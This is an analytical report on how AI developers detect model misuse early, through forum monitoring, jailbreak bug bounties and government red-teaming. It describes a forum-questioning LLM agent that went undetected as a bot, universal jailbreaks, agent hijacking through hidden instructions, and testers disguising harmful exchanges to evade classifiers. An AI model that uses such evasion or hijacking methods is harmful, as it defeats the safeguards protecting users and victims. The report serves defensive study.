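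Bossi and colleagues tested DarkBot, a system designed to ask questions in open forums. It uses 11 language-model agents to choose a thread, write a question in the forum's slang and decide whether to continue. In a simulation with 100 old discussions, DarkBot saw only the first post of each, which contained 32.3% of the hacking techniques in the full discussion. Its questions raised that share to 72.8%, revealing about one new technique for every six questions.

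The researchers then posted 20 pairs of identical messages on real forums and let DarkBot join one thread in each pair. After a week, the threads it had joined contained an average of 3.85 more items of threat intelligence than the others. It also took part in 104 other live conversations, and nobody banned it or accused it of being a bot.

This is decent evidence that asking questions brings out more information, but not that the information is true or arrives early. Someone who keeps asking for a new jailbreak may also encourage others to develop one. Posing as a member raises legal and ethical questions. According to Route Fifty's *Cyber researchers get legal tips from DOJ* (2020), the US Justice Department advises organisations that explore criminal sites to adopt written rules of engagement, document their work and build relationships with law enforcement.

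A developer can hand much of this monitoring to an intelligence firm, as Anthropic does. An established firm should already have archives, analysts who work in several languages and accounts in closed groups. But such a firm serves many kinds of customer. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* (2026), for example, offers advice to banks that check customers' identities and to companies that write software with AI. A trick that works on only one model matters mainly to that model's developer, and an outside firm can't check it against the developer's logs.

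It may be best for a developer to buy raw posts from a firm and do the filtering and testing itself. The contract should require the firm to supply the date of each post and the date the firm first saw it. Otherwise the developer can't tell how much of a delay the firm caused. The largest university archive, held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, is not a substitute because the Centre licenses it only to academic researchers.

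### From millions of posts to a short list

The more often the software collects posts, the more it catches before they are deleted. If it visits a channel once a day, it has a one-in-four chance of catching a message that the author deletes after six hours, whereas visiting every six hours catches every such message. It should save the original wording as well as any translation, because investigators may later need to search for the exact text.

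Filtering is harder, as the March 2026 study from the Cambridge centre shows. Hughes and colleagues searched their collection of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". After dropping threads that began before ChatGPT's release month, they had 97,895 left. They then asked a language model to pick out threads about "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from plain-language instructions) and about hacking done the same way. Roughly 80% of the 2,603 threads the model kept were relevant, but it nearly always put them in the wrong subcategory.

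The model also gave a misleading picture of what people were doing. It returned long discussions of AI coding, as instructed, but left out more common uses that appeared in random samples. Hughes and colleagues concluded that such a tool mostly finds what you already know to ask for. Early detection requires finding unexpected uses, so somebody should read a random sample of the rejected posts every week.

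Software that sorts threads by topic has a related weakness. Hughes and colleagues used a program that required at least ten threads to form a topic. When they checked it on discussion boards devoted to AI, it left 43.7% of the threads unsorted. A new method discussed in only three threads would always be left unsorted, so the unsorted threads are a good place to look for new methods.

Even tidying the text can remove evidence. Paladini and colleagues tried automatic spelling correction, which turned "spamming" into "slamming", and dropped it because it made their software worse at recognising threats.

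### Why the number of posts is a poor warning

Flashpoint counted 6,309,872 advertisements for AI services on Telegram in September 2026 and 13,629,088 in October. These figures count all posts that match the firm's search queries, including posts by would-be buyers, so they don't measure the number of sellers, services or attacks. Flashpoint warns that sellers repeat advertisements across channels and that it changes its queries as threats change. It doesn't publish the queries or the number of distinct advertisements, so the rise could reflect more sellers, more posts per seller or a broader search.

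Repetition alone could explain the increase. An automated account that posts one advertisement an hour in each of 500 channels would produce 372,000 posts in October. Twenty such accounts would produce 7.4 million, slightly more than the entire increase.

Narrower counts are somewhat more informative. Flashpoint's count of posts about using AI to defeat identity checks tripled between July and September, then fell by 11% in October, while Flashpoint's total for all AI-related posts almost doubled. But a falling count can also mislead. Hughes and colleagues found that talk about generating articles automatically peaked early and declined, and they suspect people stopped discussing the method because it worked and they knew how to use it.

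Grouping near-identical posts, as the JailbreakHub researchers did, removes most of the repetition. The number of separate authors is then a better guide than the number of posts. The next table uses invented figures to compare an "unlocked" chatbot that sellers advertise heavily with the landlord script.

| Measure | Chatbot, week 1 | Chatbot, week 2 | Landlord script, week 1 | Landlord script, week 2 |
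|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 4,000 | 8,200 | 6 | 19 |
| Distinct texts | 35 | 34 | 5 | 16 |
| Authors | 21 | 20 | 4 | 14 |

Posts about the chatbot doubled, but no new sellers appeared. The landlord script would not be noticeable in any total, but the number of people writing about it more than tripled.

The threshold for an alarm should depend on how many methods the developer tracks. Suppose an average of four people a week write about a given method. If people post independently, nine or more will write about it by chance in about 2% of weeks, and 14 or more in fewer than one week in 10,000. With 1,000 such methods to track, a threshold of nine gives about 21 false alarms a week, and a threshold of 14 gives about one every three months. Real users copy one another, so false alarms would be more frequent than this, and a seller with several accounts can look like many people.

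### Testing what sellers claim

Advertisements are weak evidence that a method works. One much-publicised "dark" chatbot soon left the market, and people who said they were its developers admitted on a forum that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone can download. If that is true, OpenAI would have found nothing by searching its logs for the service. Hughes and colleagues, who quote the post, found many requests for free access to such products but no significant evidence that the products had helped anyone.

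Sellers also use AI as a marketing label. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a seller who promoted a connection to Claude when advertising an updated version of Cobalt Strike, an established hacking tool. Sophos thinks products marketed this way often add convenience and automation but little new technique. In October 2026, Flashpoint found someone selling an agent called Nexus Code. The seller claimed it was built on Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and had already attacked real targets. Nobody has independently verified either claim.

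Good reviews don't prove that a seller's offer is genuine. Sophos saw two newcomers offer access to AI models and quickly receive endorsements from other users, who may have been satisfied customers or the sellers' friends. Complaints are probably more trustworthy, because a buyer who says that a jailbreak has stopped working has little reason to lie.

A developer can test a jailbreak found on a forum by trying it on a copy of the model with the same safeguards that customers face. Staff then make the same requests without the jailbreak, since the model might have answered anyway. They need to try it many times, because a jailbreak that works once in 20 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. It takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work. Staff should also test quickly. Hughes and colleagues report that, from late 2024 onwards, forum users told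 one another that jailbreaks usually lasted a week or only a few days, so a method that fails in testing may still have worked when the seller posted it.

Developers can check other claims against their own records. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes someone selling accounts with looser restrictions, which OpenAI and Anthropic reserve for vetted security teams. ReliaQuest, another security company, couldn't fully verify the offer. OpenAI and Anthropic could, because they know which customers have these accounts and can look for signs that someone else is using one. A fraud method like the landlord script may not need to bypass any safeguard, so developers can search their logs for accounts that are following it.

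### Matching posts to accounts

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case in which posts and logs supported each other. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that someone was using to develop malware for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the user asked for separate components, many of which had legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. The user also revised the same code across several conversations, which suggested a serious project, but a professional security tester might do the same.

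OpenAI saw the account holders posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups. This made an innocent explanation much less likely and helped OpenAI link the accounts to those groups. The posts didn't show whether anyone had used the malware, and OpenAI could not verify anything that happened outside its own service. The company disabled the accounts and shared technical indicators with industry partners.

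OpenAI doesn't say whether the posts led investigators to the accounts or the accounts led them to the posts. Monitoring Telegram provided the warning if the posts came first in the investigation, but otherwise it only helped to establish who the users were. OpenAI also gives no dates and doesn't explain how it matched the posts to the accounts. In general, a screenshot or a sample of code is the best link, because investigators can search the logs for the same text. A matching username is much weaker evidence, since anyone can choose one.

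A referral to the people who search the logs should therefore include a summary of the threat, the original text, any samples, and the time of posting. It should also clearly distinguish what the seller claimed from what staff confirmed. In the landlord case, the investigators took four days to find matching accounts, but they might have needed only an afternoon if they'd had one of the ring's messages to search for.

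### How early forum warnings arrive

Researchers have built and tested several early-warning systems for hacking and stolen data, and the results give some idea of what monitoring could achieve for AI misuse. *Early Warnings of Cyber Threats in Online Discussions* (Sapienza, Shakarian and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that collected tweets from 69 security experts every hour. It discarded every word in its dictionaries of ordinary and technical terms, and kept new words that appeared alongside terms such as "botnet" or "phishing". It then searched for those words on nearly 200 hacking and fraud sites.

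Between September 2016 and January 2017, the system issued 661 warnings. A majority of five annotators judged about 84% of them relevant to a current or imminent threat, and the false alarms were mostly foreign words or overly general terms. That precision is less impressive given that the annotators could look up what had happened after each warning, and that 94 of the warnings concerned a single piece of malware, Mirai.

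Mirai is also the system's best result. The first warning came on 5 September 2016, and on 21 October attackers used Mirai to make Twitter, Netflix and PayPal unreachable. Sapienza and colleagues report a lead time of 49 days, though their dates give 46. The system warned this early because experts were sharing a public blog post. The hacking forums did not contribute until 1 October, 20 days before the attack and a day after someone released Mirai's source code on one of them. The system warned of one data breach only a day before the press reported it, and of another a day after.

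An older system from the same research group found more of the relevant material. *Darknet and Deepnet Mining for Proactive Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence* (Nunes, Diab and colleagues, 2016) reports that the system recognised 92% of hacking products on marketplaces and 80% of hacking discussions on forums, and produced about 305 warnings a week. These figures show how much it found on the sites it read, but don't show how early the warnings came.

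A published lead time may also be measured against something other than harm. In *Can We Unmask the Underground?*, Hassane Amadou, Fouad and Motii (2026) group forum users by what they write and report finding communities up to a year earlier than a method based on who replies to whom. In their main example, they placed 53% of the previously isolated members of a later community in a "Hacking & Security" group two years earlier. That label would be unlikely to alert anyone on a hacking forum. The approach could still help a developer find people who share an interest in jailbreaks but never talk to each other.

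In the broadest test, Paladini and colleagues compared 88 million forum posts with 75,000 security reports and news articles from 2002 to 2023. About 65% of the security-related terms they matched appeared on the forums first, but this advantage had been shrinking since 2012. They suggest that greater scrutiny or a move to other channels may explain the decline. The forums' advantage may also come partly from their size, because a given word is likely to appear earlier in the larger collection.

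### Interest, alarm and actual use

The available evidence on criminal use of AI seems to conflict. The Cambridge study found much interest but little disruption. Intelligence firms report rapid growth. Flashpoint, whose figure Neves repeats, reported a 1,500% rise in discussions of malicious AI use between November and December 2025. Developers describe a smaller number of cases, some serious, including the espionage campaign and the dating apps that Anthropic uncovered.

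The Cambridge study is the most careful of the three in examining what forum members say. In addition to the software searches, two researchers analysed 3,203 threads by hand, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. They found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability. Beginners mostly preferred ready-made hacking scripts, and experienced members mocked people who posted AI-written malware. Hughes and colleagues summarise their advice to industry and governments as "don't panic".

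All three accounts can be partly right because they cover different people. The Cambridge study covers forums that anyone can join, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see invite-only groups. The studio behind the dating apps had no reason to discuss its business on a hacking forum. Sophos thinks some criminals may be experimenting quietly. Developers can see such people in their logs, but the cases they publish are notable rather than typical.

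They also measure different things. Advertisements may have doubled, as Flashpoint says, even if few buyers get much out of the products, as Hughes and colleagues say. OpenAI's malware case is consistent with both views. A criminal group used ChatGPT persistently, but OpenAI found no evidence that the group gained abilities it couldn't have got from public sources. Not all the firms exaggerate. ReliaQuest also has services to sell, but like the Cambridge researchers, it found that most forum users were trying to exploit existing models.

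Timing may explain some of the rest, because the Cambridge data end on 10 December 2025 and models have become far more capable since then. Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with AI specialists since January 2026, which could be an early sign that criminals are finding the technology worth paying for.

Prices might reveal such a change sooner than post counts. In 2023, one seller in the Cambridge collection charged a dollar for each fake nude image. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what such services charge as a rough measure of how well safeguards work, since a bypass should cost more if it becomes harder to find. The seller of vetted security accounts that ReliaQuest followed raised the price from $140 to as much as $600, citing high demand. But these are asking prices, and a seller who wants to look popular can raise them without making a sale.

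## Paying outsiders to report jailbreaks

Criminals pay for jailbreaks, and developers do too, through bug bounties. Developers hope that someone honest will find and report a method before a threat actor finds it, so that they are warned before any harm is done.

### Why jailbreaks fit badly into a bug bounty

In an ordinary software bounty, a researcher reports a flaw that would let an attacker access someone else's data or computer, and an engineer reproduces it from the report and corrects the code. Jailbreaks are harder to confirm and fix. One that works in 5% of attempts may fail when the reviewer tries it, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. A new classifier is only a partial fix. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

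Most companies don't accept reports of jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products. More than a third had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 11 mentioned jailbreaks, and 3 of those treated them as eligible. Google said it refused them because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and a complete fix may not be feasible. The first reason applies poorly to misuse, though it makes sense in software security, where someone who can attack only themselves threatens nobody else. The user of a jailbroken model is the attacker, and the victim may be someone who has never used the chatbot.

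### Setting the rules

Bounty organisers must decide what to pay for, how much to pay, who may enter, how long to run the bounty and what entrants may publish. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) applies a similar list, drawn up by an advocacy group called the Algorithmic Justice League, to bounties for finding bias in AI. Organisers of a jailbreak bounty must also define what counts as a successful jailbreak, which is probably the hardest rule to write.

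OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) tested jailbreaks on ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten answered with one jailbreak prompt, starting from a new chat and without setting off the moderation system. It offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several prompts.

The length of the exam strongly affects a jailbreak's chance of qualifying. A jailbreak that gets a full answer to any one question 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting through five questions in a single run, and an 11% chance of getting through ten. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) sets five questions, so a less reliable jailbreak has a better chance of qualifying than it would on a longer exam.

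Some bounties set a minimum success rate instead. In a separate programme for abuse and safety risks, OpenAI (2026) pays for attacks that hijack a customer's AI agent through text the agent reads, but only if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold would be too strict for jailbreaks. A hijacker may get only one chance, when the agent visits a page, but a jailbreaker can keep trying, so a method that works once in 20 attempts is still useful to a criminal.

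Limiting who can enter a bounty makes the workload easier to manage but can leave some jailbreaks unreported. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the company kept its bounty invite-only so that staff could give timely feedback. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists such restrictions as a weakness of AI bounties, since someone who comes across a jailbreak but has no invitation may have nowhere to report it. But open programmes have become harder to run now that anyone can use a language model to write a plausible report. GitHub split its software bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). Google froze its bounty for open-source software amid a similar flood, according to Garland's *Google's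 Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (2026).

Rules on duplicates affect how quickly people report. In its bounty for software flaws, Anthropic pays only for the first report it can reproduce, which rewards speed. 0DIN, an independent AI bounty backed by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also pays for some duplicates. If two people report the same flaw of at least medium severity within seven days, they split the reward. For minor flaws, the second person gets half the full amount and the third gets a fifth. Duplicate reports are useful to a developer because if three people independently find a jailbreak in the same week, criminals will probably find it too.

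How early a bounty can give warning depends largely on whether it runs before or after release. Anthropic opened its 2024 bounty on safeguards it had not yet released, so it could fix any weakness before the public had access. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited attacks on ChatGPT agent after its release, when threat actors could already use it. One advantage of running a bounty after release is that entrants test the product customers use, including any changes since launch.

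### Anthropic's tests of 2024 and 2025

The best-documented results come from Anthropic's tests of its classifiers on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a private bounty that offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months, and none succeeded. However, the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

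In February 2025, Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and invited anyone to attack it, with eight questions about chemical weapons. HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic added prize money on the third day.

No entrant got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four did in the last two days, one of them with a clear universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. Anthropic paid $20,000 for the clear universal jailbreak, $10,000 to the first entrant to get through all eight questions, and a total of $25,000 to the other two. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, so the $55,000 averaged roughly $15 an hour, though nearly all of them earned nothing.

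In some ways the challenge was easier than real misuse. An automated grader told entrants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

These results are too limited to show that the prototype was secure and the improved version was not. The single clear success in the public challenge suggests that a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find on average. If that average is right, a 3,000-hour test will find none about 44% of the time, assuming entrants are equally skilled and find jailbreaks at a steady rate. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore fairly weak evidence of safety, especially if criminals will spend far more hours on the model than the entrants did.

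Anthropic ran another private round in May 2025 on classifiers it had not yet released. It raised the top reward to $25,000, then moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4.

### What the current programmes pay

None of the big three developers has a general public bounty for jailbreaks. Anthropic excludes them from its public bounty and asks people to report them by email instead, though since July 2026 it has accepted jailbreaks that let people use Claude Fable 5 for hacking through a separate HackerOne programme. Anthropic's announcement of that programme doesn't include a reward amount. In July 2026, OpenAI made its bounty for biological dangers a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

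Google's AI bounty does not pay for jailbreaks, whether universal or narrow. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google considers a bounty the wrong format for problems with a model's content and asks users to report them through its products. The highest standard reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum reward at $30,000.

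0DIN buys jailbreaks for many companies' models, but at low prices. Its *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards and excludes some easy targets, such as questions to Claude about illegal drugs. Rewards of $15,000 are for rarer findings, such as a way to extract a model's weights.

| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Who may enter | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
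| Anthropic, private | Universal jailbreaks for weapons of mass destruction | $25,000 (May 2025) | Invited applicants | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic, hacking | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Not stated | Security researchers | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, ban evasion; no jailbreaks | Not stated | Public | None in the announcement |
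| Google, AI | Account and data attacks; no jailbreaks | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Public | Over $430,000 paid for AI flaws by October 2025 |
| 0DIN | Flaws in many companies' models | $1,000 for most jailbreaks, $15,000 overall | Public, with proof of identity for payment | A ranking of contributors |

According to 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, the most prolific contributor in its ranking has made 156 submissions, with a "quality ratio" of 72%. If that ratio is the share of submissions 0DIN accepted, even this very experienced tester has had more than a quarter rejected.

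Software flaws still earn much more than jailbreaks. OpenAI's security bounty now pays up to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times the reward for a universal jailbreak. The program rewarded reports of 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

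The closest evidence on whether higher rewards would bring in more jailbreaks comes from software bug bounties. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. Over the next six months, the number of flaws found each month rose by about 37%. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while two Google bounties with unchanged rewards showed no significant rise. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few of them were unusually productive, and veterans turned to more valuable targets.

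Wang and colleagues caution that other events may have contributed, and all of this evidence is about software flaws. If it also applies to jailbreaks, a developer should put extra money into rewards for the most serious findings, where a few skilled people can make a large difference.

Those people may be getting scarcer. Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI models, has a community of about 15,000. Its chief executive thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work, because attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The best performer in the original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's latest contest offers $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, but only for hijacking agents through hidden instructions. The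 victim of such an attack is the model's user, so the contest may protect customers well but won't reveal much about how customers use models to harm others.

### What bounty hunters don't look for

Bounty participants look for whatever the bounty pays for. Everyone in Anthropic's public challenge spent the week on chemical weapons, and a participant who came across a new way to run a romance scam would have had no reason to report it. Fraud often needs no jailbreak, so there may be nothing to submit. Google's (2023) criteria for AI reports also excluded harmful uses that are already possible with other tools. The hypothetical landlord fraud would have failed those criteria, because a person can write a letter from a fake landlord without AI.

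The mismatch also appears in records of actual harm. Piao and colleagues compared companies' policies with 320 incidents from a public database and found that most of them concerned harmful content, while the policies mostly addressed technical flaws. The database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, so it probably over-represents harms that make news.

Developers can reduce this gap by widening what their bounties cover. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of ways to evade bans and to manipulate the signals that mark an account as trustworthy. Such methods are useful to a scam ring or a reseller whatever it asks the model to do. OpenAI also considers other flaws case by case, provided that they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. Requiring a specific remedy rules out much fraud, because no specific change would stop a model from writing the friendly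 messages that scammers use.

Paying people to report misuse they find is more promising than paying them to invent it. Anthropic already accepts reports from people who find universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media and forums. A developer could extend this to fraud and pay for, say, a scam ring's script and a few messages it sent. Staff could search the logs for the same text before paying. Somebody might stage a fake scam for the money, so the reward should depend on finding accounts and victims that the informant doesn't control. Gressel's team got scam insiders to talk, so such informants probably exist, though paying them could mean paying criminals.

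### Posting or selling a jailbreak instead

Jailbreakers who want recognition may get more of it by posting publicly than by reporting privately. In June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had broken Claude Fable 5, and posted screenshots as evidence. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Whether or not the claim was true, any criminals who followed the account could read it as soon as Anthropic's staff could.

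Bounties can also offer recognition. Anthropic named the winners of its public challenge, and 0DIN credits finders in its published advisories and lets them appear on its ranking. OpenAI's biology bounty offers less recognition because its confidentiality agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Developers could let entrants publish a general account of what they found once a fix works. Some people will still prefer an immediate audience, and developers will have to find their jailbreaks by reading posts on X.

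Selling a jailbreak is more likely to pay better than reporting it when the reward is small. A seller who charged 100 customers $20 each would make $2,000, at least twice what 0DIN lists for an ordinary jailbreak. But the seller would have to find those customers quickly, since forum users said jailbreaks usually lasted a week or less. Matching OpenAI's $50,000 would take 2,500 customers at that price. Many people also have no plans to sell. In the JailbreakHub data, most accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once, and a modest reward might have persuaded some of them to report it privately.

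A bounty can work even if it pays less than criminals would, because a bounty hunter can discover the same jailbreak independently. Suppose bounty hunters spend 3,000 hours a month looking for a particular jailbreak and criminals spend 1,000. If both groups are equally skilled, the bounty hunters will find it first three times out of four. Raising the reward improves these odds by attracting more hours of searching, even if no criminal ever reports a jailbreak to collect it. This reasoning doesn't apply to methods that only criminals would think to look for, which again include most methods of fraud.

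### Who else learns about a finding

Confidentiality keeps a jailbreak from spreading before the developer has dealt with it, but it also prevents other developers, whose models may have the same weakness, from learning about it. An entrant in OpenAI's biology bounty can't warn Google about a prompt that works on both companies' models. OpenAI could share the prompt through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, but the entrant can't check whether it did.

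In the rules of its software bounty, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. The promise is of limited use because this bounty excludes jailbreaks, and Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell anyone about a flaw in its systems until it gives written confirmation. A jailbreak bounty could state more clearly that entrants may tell other affected developers privately and must wait only before publishing.

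An independent bounty can share findings more widely because it doesn't belong to one developer. 0DIN tries to notify the company whose model is affected and offers it the full report. It also sells its findings to companies that want to test their own systems, and tests known jailbreaks on new models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) describes such testing on Fable 5. If a flaw is in an application and 0DIN can reach the company responsible, it gives the company up to 120 days before publishing. It sets no deadline for flaws in the models themselves, and publishes only when it judges that the method no longer matters much for mainstream models. Having no deadline is sensible for a jailbreak that may never be completely fixed, but it puts less pressure on the developer to fix it.

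The intermediary also adds delay. 0DIN aims to check a report within two weeks, and it contacts the affected company only after agreeing on terms with the finder. In the landlord example, two weeks with an intermediary would have cut the lead time from 21 days to seven, less than the 13 days the developer needed.

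## Working with trusted testers and academic researchers

Bounty hunters attack a model from the outside, as a criminal would. A developer can also show a few trusted outside testers how its safeguards work, so that they find weaknesses sooner and report them privately. Academic researchers look for many of the same weaknesses, but they usually choose their own subjects, work without special access and publish what they find.

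### What trusted testers can see

Government institutes are the best-documented trusted testers. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with CAISI when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with it in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

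The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four UK AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. UK AISI does this both to help developers and to inform governments about AI's risks, so a developer that invites it to test a model is also showing that model's weaknesses to a government.

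These arrangements are voluntary, and developers decide how much to reveal. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that from May 2025 the company gave UK AISI prototypes of safeguards, model variants without certain guardrails, OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could attack other safeguards separately, and stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers.

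Anthropic gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they can see progress that a criminal, who sees only refusals, would miss. If a score drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the tester knows that the last change of wording helped, even if the request was still refused.

Few independent researchers get anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), which compares seven developers, credits Anthropic with giving employee-level access to one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Most of the other entries are models whose weights anyone can download. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a diverse set of outside testers.

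Testing before release can provide the earliest warning. If a tester reports a jailbreak 30 days before release and the developer needs 13 days to confirm and repair it, as in the landlord example, the repair is ready 17 days before customers can use the model. But testers with deep access also discover flaws that threat actors might never find. Towards the end of UK AISI's work with OpenAI, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. Someone without the testers' exemption would probably have lost their account before finishing.

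### What government testers found

CAISI's clearest published success came from testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI received early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

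CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. That speed is a poor guide to how fast a developer can deal with a jailbreak, because the attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, which could be fixed by repairing specific code. The attack was also unlike most misuse in that it threatened ChatGPT's customers instead of starting with one.

UK AISI's work is more directly related to misuse. Between May and August 2025, it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its rules, or retrain classifiers. The testers also found settings that let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. A developer would struggle to discover such a gap from its own abuse telemetry, because the conversations that pass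 through the gap aren't flagged.

Government testers working with Anthropic found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the whole family of attacks, because patching one version would have left the others working. The testers also built software that refined a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic published no dates for these findings, so it is unclear how much warning each provided.

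Governments also know things that a company can't easily learn. Specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, worked with Anthropic on a classifier for nuclear misuse. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company now runs the classifier on Claude traffic, and that early data suggest it works well. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably use knowledge that they could not send to a developer through unclassified channels.

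Developers also share information with the government. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify officials when it identified significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns, and to let them test the new safeguards. Officials can also receive information about a jailbreak without the developer's involvement. During the dispute over Amazon's report on Fable 5, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

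The main weakness of government testing as a way to detect misuse early is its narrow range. CAISI concentrates on national security. Four months before xAI signed its agreement, users flooded X with sexualised images made by Grok. A test for biological or hacking risks would probably not have covered that problem.

### Specialists from outside government

Non-profit groups and contracted experts can cover some of what governments leave out. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists METR, an organisation that evaluates models, among the company's outside testers, and describes separate tests in which external experts examine how Claude handles particular policy topics. Before the 2024 American elections, for example, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, to look for outdated election information in Claude's answers. Anthropic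 then added a banner that sent users to better sources. This work was useful, but it concerned the model's mistakes more than its misuse.

The non-profit FAR.AI spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial weaknesses, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*. It still criticised the design because the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used its tools, so anyone who defeated the monitoring might defeat much of the rest. OpenAI could not have learned this from a count of successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI also spent far less time than the more than 5,000 hours that OpenAI reports for its campaigns to test biological safeguards, which suggests that a small group's judgement can be more useful than its attack attempts.

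Child-safety organisations can't simply test whether a model will produce sexual images of children and send the developer the results. *FLARE-AI* points out that possessing or submitting such images can be a crime, even if they are meant as evidence. The organisations can still tell a developer what coded terms offenders use or where offenders gather, and the developer can look for these signs in its logs.

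A similar arrangement would suit fraud, because a tenants' advice charity might recognise the invented landlord script from complaints long before an AI specialist did. But none of these published accounts describes a trusted tester looking for scams, and a charity that hears from victims can warn only after the harm has begun.

### From a researcher's discovery to a paper

Ideally, researchers who get a method of misuse to work tell the affected companies privately, wait while the companies confirm and fix the problem, and then publish. The private notice is the developer's first warning. If researchers skip it, the developer and any threat actors who read the paper learn of the method on the same day.

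Anthropic set an early example with *Many-shot jailbreaking*, which it published in April 2024. The method exploited the growing length of prompts that models could accept. Before publishing, Anthropic described it confidentially to researchers at universities and rival companies, and introduced some countermeasures of its own. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how much notice the rivals had.

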